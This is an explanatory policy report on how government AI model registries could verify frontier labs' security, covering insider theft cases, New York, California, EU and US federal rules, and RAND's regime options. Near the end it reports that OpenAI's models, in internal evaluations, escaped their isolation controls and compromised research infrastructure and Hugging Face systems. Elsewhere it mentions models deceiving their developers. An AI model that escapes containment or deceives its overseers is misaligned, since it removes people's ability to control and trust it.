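# Using a model registry to check the security of AI labs

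## What a model registry is and why lab security concerns governments

A model registry is a government database in which companies record their most capable AI models and a fixed set of facts about each model and the company responsible for it. Governments keep similar databases for medicines, industrial chemicals, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. One proposed use of a model registry is to help officials find out whether companies protect their models against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access, both in their buildings and on their networks.

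When a company finishes training a model, it has a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which hold everything the model learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, without the company's involvement or the safeguards it puts around its own service. The file is stored on servers in a data centre, and some of the staff can access it. A government wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could break in and copy the file, or whether a dishonest employee could steal it. The company may know the answer, but the government knows only what the company chooses to tell it, unless it has another way to find out.

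A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Labs are the companies that develop them. The registrar is the public office that runs a registry, and the security file is the part of a registry entry that describes how a lab protects its model, with supporting evidence. An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who could misuse it.

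### Registering, attesting, verifying and licensing

Discussions of registries tend to conflate four acts that give a government very different amounts of knowledge. To see the difference, suppose a lab has a rule that nobody may copy a model's weights alone. The storage system releases the file only after one engineer requests it and a second approves. The rule is meant to stop insiders, but it also hinders an outsider who has stolen a single password.

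To register a model, a lab enters itself and the model on the government's list and fills in a form. If the form covers only the model's name, size and developer, officials learn nothing about the two-person rule. If it also covers security, the lab might write that two people must approve every copy of the weights. Officials then know how the lab describes its security, which is useful because they can ask what "every copy" includes.

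Self-attestation is a lab's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. The requirement must already exist, such as a regulation that two people approve each copy of a model. Where the law punishes false statements, signing carries legal risk, so an executive has a reason to question the security team first. But the executive can sign in good faith and still be wrong, for example if everyone has forgotten an old backup server that sits outside the approval system.

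Verification is a check, by someone other than the lab, that a stated measure exists and works. An inspector might check some entries in the past six months' copy log for the second approver, then use one engineer's account to try to copy the file. The inspector may also find the forgotten server, but only by searching for places that hold weights instead of relying on the lab's own list. Even then, the inspection covers only some systems on some days.

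Licensing is a rule that an activity may not begin or continue without government approval. A government could forbid a lab to release a model until the two-person rule is in place. This gives the government power over the lab, but no knowledge that it did not have already: a licence that rests on a signed form is only as good as the form. (Whether a registry should come with such power at all is a matter of dispute.)

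Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, separate these acts in a similar way in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketched a possible government-run regime for AI. In their sketch, a lab registers its model and assesses itself, officials place it in a risk tier, the lab submits a security plan, and officials review and approve the plan and carry out inspections. Audits and reports continue after that. Their term "compliance verification" is broader than verification in the sense of an outside check because it includes the reports a firm files about itself, so a regime can do a good deal of it without anyone visiting a lab.

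### From a national register to a passage on security

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) argued for a registry because governments did not know who was building the most powerful models. Gillian Hadfield held a chair at the University of Toronto and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company. Under their plan, developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have to confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office. The developers would keep the models. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof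 of registration.

That list does not include how a lab guards its model. The three authors discuss security only for the registry itself, which they wanted to be safe from hackers because of what it would hold. They also kept registration separate from licensing. They wrote that the registry need not impose any other substantive duty, though it would be a foundation if policymakers later decided that some uses of AI needed a licence.

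The following year, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) added lab security to the list of things a registry entry should contain. The paper is much longer than the earlier proposal and came from Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance. Hadfield co-wrote it, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. It called for developers to register before public deployment and to revisit their entries twice a year.

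They wrote that a government could use a registry to ensure that labs are "establishing and maintaining sufficiently rigorous security and cybersecurity measures". They pointed to nuclear power plants, which must give security plans to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and to drug companies that handle controlled substances, which must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and keep strict physical security and inventory controls. For AI, a registry entry could cover how a lab protects its weights, architecture, training data and source code, how it guards against misuse of its public interface, and its emergency plans for a leak. For models that pose a serious chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, they suggested that governments might run background checks and record who has access, as the United States does for people who work with certain pathogens.

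There was no consensus on what counts as sufficient cybersecurity at a frontier lab, and nobody had tested the labs' security policies in real conditions. A smaller company might struggle to pay for a full-time security team. Verifying labs' security would also be expensive for the government, since an agency would have to employ cybersecurity experts or hire outside auditors.

McKernon and colleagues recommend that developers describe the cybersecurity measures that protect key components of their models, including the weights, training data and source code, and report how they protect personal information. They also recommend that governments adopt a common framework for judging AI security and name a set of acceptable standards, which might become mandatory later. One candidate for the framework is RAND's security levels, which grade protection by the strongest attacker it should withstand.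 The recommendations don't yet require labs to meet any of those standards or officials to check whether the descriptions are true.

This follows from a principle the report adopts earlier, that a registry should mostly collect information labs already have and should contain no mandatory standards or licensing. That approach seems sensible for getting a first registry through a legislature in 2024, but it leaves the registrar unable to do what the passage says a registry could do. For the two-person rule, the registrar would have only a statement that the rule exists. Most of the difficulty in using a registry for security is finding out whether such statements are true.

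The recommendation also leaves out physical security and covers only cybersecurity, although the passage opens by noting that labs and safety advocates want both. Elsewhere, McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting detailed information on hardware, partly because a list of data-centre locations would be useful to a saboteur. That is a real concern, but a registrar who strictly followed both pieces of advice would know little about the buildings where the model weights are stored.

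### Why a lab may spend too little

A lab already has plenty of reasons to guard its weights. They cost a great deal to produce, and a competitor who obtained them would save that money. Why, then, should their security concern a government?

The usual reason given for government concern is that much of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the lab. Suppose a security measure costs *c* per year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by *d*, and a theft would cost the lab *L* and everyone else *H*. A lab that considers only its own losses buys the measure when *c* < *dL*, but the measure is worth buying for society as a whole when *c* < *d*(*L* + *H*). The lab therefore doesn't buy measures that cost between *dL* and *d*(*L* + *H*), even though society would benefit from them.

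In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion, the measure saves the lab an average of $20 million a year, so even a careful and honest lab has a financial reason to reject it. If the theft would also do $5 billion of damage to others, the average total saving is $70 million a year. Rejecting the measure is then a mistake, but the lab's accounts don't show it because they leave out the damage to others.

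The argument depends heavily on *H*, which is very hard to estimate. If stolen weights would mostly help a rival sell a cheaper chatbot, *H* is small and the lab's own interest gives it nearly all the incentive it needs to protect them. If they would help a hostile state attack power grids, or help a group make a biological weapon, *H* could be larger than the value of the company. The lab's own interest would then be too weak an incentive, and the threat of lawsuits would not make up the difference because the lab could not pay the damages. Mitch and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They think catastrophic risk may justify strict government standards, while a milder view of the danger may justify only industry schemes or voluntary cooperation, and they warn that overly strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

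They also report that the bodies behind the seven older regimes acted because they believed market forces alone gave too little protection, though this is only weak evidence that the belief was right. On AI, they say only that competitive pressure and uneven practice raise doubts about whether self-regulation is enough, although some labs have made voluntary security commitments. An outsider also cannot easily tell a lab that has spent too little on security from one that has spent enough, which is a further problem with leaving security to the market.

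### Two cases from the courts

Court records give some idea of how people steal from AI companies, but they are a skewed sample because unnoticed thefts never reach court.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on the systems that run Google's AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's protections at length. Prosecutors had a reason to include this account, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The account resembles a fairly good security file. Google had guards across its campus, cameras on most building entrances and badge readers at the doors. It required two-factor authentication, monitored certain data transfers out of its network, logged employees' uploads to outside storage, and limited the trade secrets in question to staff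 whose work related to them.

According to the indictment, Ding got past all this by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In December 2023 Google noticed a separate upload and questioned Ding, who signed a statement that he had deleted everything. After learning that Ding had pitched investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up, Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads around 29 December, about nineteen months after the first one. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

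In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A judge later overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

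So the case is poor evidence of state espionage. It is no evidence of stolen weights, since the documents concerned chips and data-centre software, and weights are far too large to smuggle out as notes. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) also reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the material. The case does illustrate the difference between describing security measures and checking them. If a registry of the 2024 design had existed, Google could have truthfully listed every one of those measures while Ding was taking the files. An inspector who tried pasting a confidential document into a notes application and uploading the result might have found the weakness.

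The most recent case is from autumn 2026. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported for the Associated Press that a hidden audio recorder was found at OpenAI on 30 September, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. The room had no security camera when the recorder was planted. OpenAI traced it to one of its engineers and said the engineer had planted it a few days earlier and planned to place more. The company fired the engineer and called in the FBI. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations.

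The charge is unproven, and the complaint does not explain why the engineer wanted the recordings. Prosecutors seeking to keep him in custody argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. That is a weaker claim than saying a government sent him. The episode suggests that an insider may target executives' conversations rather than the servers. A security description limited to cybersecurity could easily have left out the room where those conversations took place. OpenAI said it had no indication "at this time" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI's investigation was still open when the company said this.

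## What existing laws record about lab security

New York comes closest to having a registry like those proposed in 2023 and 2024. It requires large AI companies to complete an online form by 1 January 2027. California, the European Union and the US federal government also collect some information, or have tried to. These efforts can be compared by whom the government records, what a lab must say about its security, who can read the answer, and whether anyone may check it.

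### New York's registration form

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Under the Act, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, meaning a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The deadline to register is the day the law takes effect.

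Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which appears in full in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists what the company must file:

- its identity and every name it does business under
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its owners
- three people who will answer questions from the government

The ownership rule requires private companies to name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, so a company with scattered shareholders may have nobody to name.

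Nothing on the list concerns security. The list also omits the company's models, so New York strictly has a register of companies rather than a model registry. An official could use the completed form to find a contact at the lab, but not to check whether the lab has a security measure such as a two-person rule for copying weights.

The ownership list has some indirect value. If an investment fund controlled by a foreign state held 6% of a private lab, officials would see the fund's name and could ask what access came with the stake. But the list would not help them find spies or dishonest employees who own no shares.

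Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and lets the office decide the form. On a plain reading, the office could also ask about security. A lab's lawyers might argue that the legislature listed names, addresses, owners and contacts because it wanted a short administrative filing. A long security questionnaire would probably be easier to defend if the office first made a formal rule.

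A company renews its statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the filed information changes materially. That information is about names and owners, so a lab could move all its weights to a new data centre in another state without having to update the statement.

The Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. Unlike a licensing law, the Act has no approval step. A company that files a complete and honest statement and pays its share of the office's costs complies with section 1428, even if its servers are poorly secured. The office then publishes the names of the companies that have filed.

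### New York's published frameworks

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with security in a different section, 1421, which requires each large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", follow it and publish it on its website. The framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects, most of them about finding and reducing catastrophic risks. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

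The registrar therefore gets security information only from what companies publish online, as anyone can. The Act's rulemaking section supports this reading, because it says the office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which would be an odd provision if they already had to.

The required description is also narrow. It covers the cybersecurity of model weights, but not source code, training data, chip designs or the physical security of buildings. Linwei Ding took documents about Google's chips and data-centre software, and the recorder at OpenAI was in a conference room, so a framework could satisfy this clause without addressing the weakness in either case.

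The meaning of "unreleased" is also in some doubt, because the Act doesn't define it. The word most naturally covers any weights a company keeps to itself, even if customers can use the model through a website. A narrower reading would leave out every model already on sale, including most of the well-known ones.

The Act sets no minimum level of protection. One lab might write that two engineers must approve each copy of the weights, and another that it limits access to staff who need it. Both have described a practice, although the state could argue that the second lab hasn't described its practice "in detail". The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, but the Act doesn't specify which ones.

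These descriptions still have more force than an ordinary company policy, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The framework is therefore a kind of self-attestation, except that the lab writes both the requirement and the claim to meet it. This probably encourages vagueness, since a precise promise is easier to break than a loose one. A cautious legal department will prefer the second lab's sentence to the first.

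The ban on false statements doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception might protect an executive who didn't know about an old backup server containing model weights. The lab could still be liable for failing to follow its framework, because that violation has no such exception.

Companies may redact a published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is reasonable, because a complete public guide to a lab's defences would help attackers. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the passages most likely to be redacted are the ones a security inspector would most want to read. No clause in the Act gives the office the full text, so the office currently sees only the version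 the public sees.

Two other kinds of report go to the office privately. In one, a large developer summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It sends this summary every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts. The summary might touch on security, for example if a model could get around the lab's oversight, but it is about what the model might do rather than how well the lab guards it.

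The other is a report of a "critical safety incident". The definition includes unauthorised access to weights and theft of weights, but only where this "results in death or bodily injury". It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody had yet come to harm, the theft would fit none of these categories. The state could therefore run its registry exactly as the law requires and never learn that someone had stolen a registered company's best model.

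The office has no stated power to inspect a lab, order a penetration test or require an audit. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Some labs may mention outside security testers there, but the Act doesn't require them to hire any. The state attorney general can sue over violations, and EconoTimes reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for this on 17 November. A lawsuit would let the state obtain internal documents, but the attorney general would first need some reason to suspect that the framework was untrue.

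### The audit New York gave up

New York's original RAISE Act came closer to verification. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement repealed the first text and set 1 January 2027 as the new starting date.

The December version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their safety and security protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers had to publish a redacted summary of the audit, send a summary to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and give the Division and the attorney general access to the unredacted protocols. That version defined the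 protocols to include both physical and technical protections.

Officials would then have had a lab's full account of its security and the opinion of an outside auditor, who would have had to examine that security. It is hard to say how good the opinion would have been, because an auditor can confirm that a protocol exists and that staff have signed the right forms without trying to copy the weights.

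The March text contains neither the audit nor the officials' access to unredacted protocols. In exchange, New York got consistency with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states as identical. A lab can now write one document for both, which saves work, and two large states with the same requirements may have more influence than either would alone. But for anyone who wants to know whether labs are secure, these benefits don't make up for losing the audit and the officials' access.

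The office could recover part of what the state gave up by using its power to add "reporting or publication requirements". The examples include sharing plans and protocols and submitting frameworks. A rule that labs must submit the unredacted security passage would fit that wording fairly well. A yearly audit would be harder to justify, because the section covers reporting information, not having someone test it. The Department of Financial Services may be more ready than most agencies to try such rules. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement against the companies it already regulates.

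### California's law, and Illinois's

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Wiley Rein reports that New York copied SB 53's framework requirement word for word, along with its thresholds for computing power and revenue. The two laws therefore have the same security provision, with the same gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody.

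California has no registration form and no official list of the companies its law covers. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, publishes its framework, and sends its incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a lab wrongly decided that it fell below the threshold, the state would have to find out some other way. In New York, officials can compare the state's list of names and addresses with the companies known to be training large models and see who is missing.

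*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Because AI changes quickly, a government may get stuck with bad rules if it writes detailed ones too early, or leave people unprotected if it waits. The report proposes trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what the companies say. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, is one of the report's writers. He has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, so the group has knowledge of both the companies and the government, and ties to both.

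On lab security, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives no official the right to enter a lab or test its defences. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Singer and colleagues themselves say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision matters a great deal for security, because one lab might write a paragraph and another thirty pages, and both could claim that their frameworks cover the protection of weights.

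The argument for gathering evidence first is less persuasive for security than for other risks. Nobody has a settled method for finding out whether an AI model would deceive its developers, so a legislature has good reason not to prescribe one. But access logs, door badges and background checks are long-established measures, and the nuclear and chemical industries, two of the seven that Mitch and colleagues studied, had security regimes long before frontier models existed. It is still uncertain how to stop the most capable state attackers, but a government can ask someone to check a lab's basic security before that is resolved.

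SB 53 has one source of outside information that New York's final text lacks. It protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer who knows about a forgotten backup server could reveal more than any form. But this depends on someone knowing about the problem, caring and being willing to take the risk of reporting it. The protection also mainly covers staff whose job is to deal with the gravest safety incidents, which may not include the person who looks after the backups.

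Illinois has passed a similar law, the AI Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026. Singer and colleagues count it among the laws that SB 53 inspired. It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a record of models as well as companies. It presumes that a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these models. As in New York, the entry doesn't cover security, because the developer only has to show that the model meets the condition.

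The larger difference is that New York and California require a large developer to describe its security and then do what it described, while Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a listed model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A lab with terrible security could therefore comply with New York's law if its framework described that security honestly, but it could not comply with Article 55.

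"Adequate" is vague. The Act's recitals, which explain its purposes but create no duties, mention theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access. They suggest using cyber and physical access controls to secure weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, a wider range of assets than the American laws cover.

A developer can have a duty to be secure without having to report on its security to the regulator. The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. An annex lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture, training data, computing power and test results, but not how the company protects the weights. The AI Office could ask for that information. What it receives routinely depends on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and the Commission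 published in July 2025.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. In its chapter on safety and security, a signatory agrees to set a "security goal" that names the kinds of attacker its defences should withstand. These must at least include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. It then chooses measures to meet the goal. An appendix gives the objectives those measures should achieve, and several of them would have mattered in the cases already described:

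- The lab keeps an internal register of every device and location that stores the model's weights, which should catch the forgotten backup server.
- It restricts physical access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspects them for unauthorised people or devices. A search of that kind might have found the recorder behind OpenAI's television, if the company counted an executive conference room as sensitive.
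- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights.

A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download, since stealing it would gain a thief little.

When a signatory releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report on its security goal, the measures in place and how those measures meet the goal. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public may get a summary without the sensitive parts. So in the EU, a regulator would probably have a confidential document for each model that records the two-person rule. That document is close to the security file a registry would need, and New York's office has no equivalent.

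Only companies that sign the Code promise to hand over a report in this form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among those that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company outside the Code still has the Article 55 duty and must show the Commission that it meets the duty by other adequate means.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation a developer has drawn up and any further information it needs to judge compliance. It could probably ask for six months of copy logs and check that each entry names a second approver. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the model's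 interface or to its source code.

Those powers are much better suited to checking a lab's documents than its security controls. Article 92 covers model evaluation, and an evaluator who queries a model through its interface learns what the model can do but very little about who can physically reach the server. Neither article provides for entering a data centre. The AI Office can therefore compare a lab's security report with its other documents and find contradictions, but it would need the lab's cooperation to learn whether a badge reader works or whether an engineer's account can copy the model file.

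### The US federal government

For a little over a year, US federal policy required AI companies to report on their security more directly than any state law does now. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process and the model weights, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

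The executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence. The statute keeps such information confidential in most circumstances. It also allows the government to inspect a company's records, premises and property, which neither New York's Act nor California's allows. The order used only the power to require reports.

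In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would tell the Bureau about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned to start within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, including some on physical and computer security, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. Companies would have reported on themselves, with no routine inspections, but officials could have asked follow-up questions and the answers would have covered models still in training, neither of which New York's form provides for.

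President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Bureau had not finalised its rule by then, and the revocation removed the instruction it was based on. A registry that relies on an executive order for its reporting duty could lose its legal basis in the same way.

The current federal approach comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 and a voluntary framework under it, whose text is unpublished. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the framework as a way to evaluate companies' advanced models before public release. It was still unclear then how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models, and whether the framework would be truly voluntary.

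On that description, the government examines what a model can do but not how the lab protects it. A model could go through the review while its weights sat on a badly guarded server. The final text might also cover security, so this is provisional. Even if it doesn't, the review could help a registrar, because a model's abilities largely determine how much damage a theft would do to people outside the lab. If inspectors were available, an official could send them first to a lab whose model could help build a biological weapon.

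The table also includes the revoked 2023 order, because it asked for the most about physical security.

| Regime | Who is recorded | What the lab must say about security | Who can see it | Whether anyone may check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, but not their models | Nothing on the registration form; a published framework describes cybersecurity for unreleased weights | The public, with redactions; the office has no stated right to the full text | No inspection or audit power; the attorney general can sue |
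| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | No register | The same published framework as in New York | The public, with redactions | No inspection or audit power; the attorney general can sue, and the law protects some whistleblowers |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Models with systemic risk and their developers | Nothing in the notification; companies that signed the Code report their security goal and measures for each model | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, with no stated power to enter premises |
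| US federal framework under Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Companies that take part | Apparently nothing, since the review is of the model | Text unpublished | The government evaluates models before release, apparently not the lab's security |
| US federal reporting under Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters | Physical and cybersecurity measures for training and for weights | The Commerce Department, in confidence | The order required reports only, though the statute behind it allows inspections |

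## How much power a registry should have and who should run it

New York, California and the EU all collect some information about lab security, but none has a stated power to send someone into a lab to test it. A legislature that wanted a stronger registry would have to decide what happens after a lab submits its security file. The registrar could just store the file, or have a veto over the lab's work. The legislature would also have to decide who does the checking and how many people that takes.

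### Recording, certifying and approving

A registry that only keeps records checks that the security file is complete and stores it. If the file includes the two-person rule for copying weights, nobody tests the rule, but the registrar can compare it with other labs' rules and punish the lab if it later turns out to have lied.

If the registry certifies labs, someone checks each lab against a published standard and the registrar records whether it passed. A lab that fails can stay in business, although it may lose customers and a government can refuse to buy from it.

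Under a licensing law, a lab may not train or release a model until it passes a security check and the registrar approves. This gives the lab the strongest reason to comply, but it also makes the registrar's mistakes more harmful. Suppose an inspector wrongly concludes that one engineer can get around the two-person rule. That mistake would embarrass the lab if the registrar only certified labs, but it could delay a product for months if the lab needed the registrar's approval.

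A registrar could also record a lab's claims about its security and have the right to check whether they are true, without judging whether the security is good enough. This needs no agreed standard, because the inspector only compares the lab's security with its claims. As under New York's law, a lab could pass by honestly describing poor security, but the government would at least know about it.

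Experience elsewhere suggests that a registry that only records what labs report would be a weak check on their security. The US Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and protected sensitive information poorly. Mitch and colleagues recount that the department then began to require outside assessments of many contractors. The contractors had fallen short even though they were attesting to existing rules, so a lab describing rules it chose itself would probably do no better.

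### Whether security standards are still too immature

McKernon and colleagues make the fullest case for a registry that only keeps records. They argued in 2024 that mandatory standards and licensing work well in mature industries where regulators understand which precautions reduce the risk, but that AI safety evaluations, lab cybersecurity and incident reporting were "still immature". They thought a mandate would force labs to adopt practices with poorly understood effects, and would probably delay models and provoke the labs into fighting the registry. They accepted that a registry might later support a separate licensing scheme.

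Some recent evidence still supports that judgement. In 2025 Mitch and colleagues also called AI security standards underdeveloped, and found that the labs' published plans drew on a patchwork of sources. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices labs use to manage risk. The institute is one of the most experienced public bodies in the field, and it still treats formal standards as future work. It wants to help develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and is not seeking to mandate anything.

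The EU's AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and its Code of Practice lists what a lab's defences should achieve. OpenAI is one of the companies that would bear the cost of such requirements, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, also calls on governments to require model developers to secure the systems they control.

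The same document reports that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McKernon and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that nobody had tested the labs' security policies in real conditions. This incident was such a test, and OpenAI's controls failed it.

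The incident can support either side. The case for leaving security to the labs is weaker now that one of them has lost control of its own test. But a standard written in 2024 to guard against foreign spies and dishonest employees might have missed an attacker that the lab itself was running.

The 2024 judgement still seems right about the hardest problems, such as keeping out the best state hackers or containing AI agents inside a lab's network. It was always weaker for basic measures. For example, requiring a lab to list every place that holds its weights needs no further research. More importantly, although immature standards are a reason not to tell labs what to do, a registrar could have had the power to inspect whether labs were doing what they said, even in 2024.

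### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve lab security, and three of them are full regimes with invented names.

Under government-enforced standards, which they call SAFE-AI, Congress passes a law that binds every developer above a threshold.

The second proposal, SecureAI, would cover only labs that want federal agencies to use their models. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. An accredited outside firm would audit the lab, and officials would grant an authorisation that might last two years. The requirements would depend on how sensitive the data is, so a model that handles personnel records would need less protection than one that analyses top-secret intelligence. The White House could set this up through a policy memo and purchasing rules, without waiting for Congress.

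In the third approach, an industry consortium writes the standards, accredits the auditors and publishes a list of certified models. No lab has to join, but members agree to accept the consortium's findings. In the last approach, labs regulate themselves without any regime, and the government helps with standards, shares intelligence about threats and offers services such as penetration tests and staff vetting.

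Mitch and colleagues rate how well each approach minimises the burden on industry. The last column below shows the burden itself, so "heavy" corresponds to their "low".

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
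| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings follow mostly from one argument. Every extra requirement gives labs another reason to stay out of a voluntary regime, so its standards have to be fairly easy to meet. Only a law requiring labs to take part avoids this problem. Mitch and colleagues give the best counterargument, which is that labs know which measures provide the most protection for the money. Labs may also take rules they helped write more seriously than rules from a government office, which they can end up following only as a formality.

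The evidence behind the ratings is limited. The research combined case studies of older US regimes, a review of published work and 17 interviews held between January and March 2025. (The text refers to seven regimes, but the list of cases has eight entries.) Few interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The most serious limitation is that there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies actually are, so Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security.

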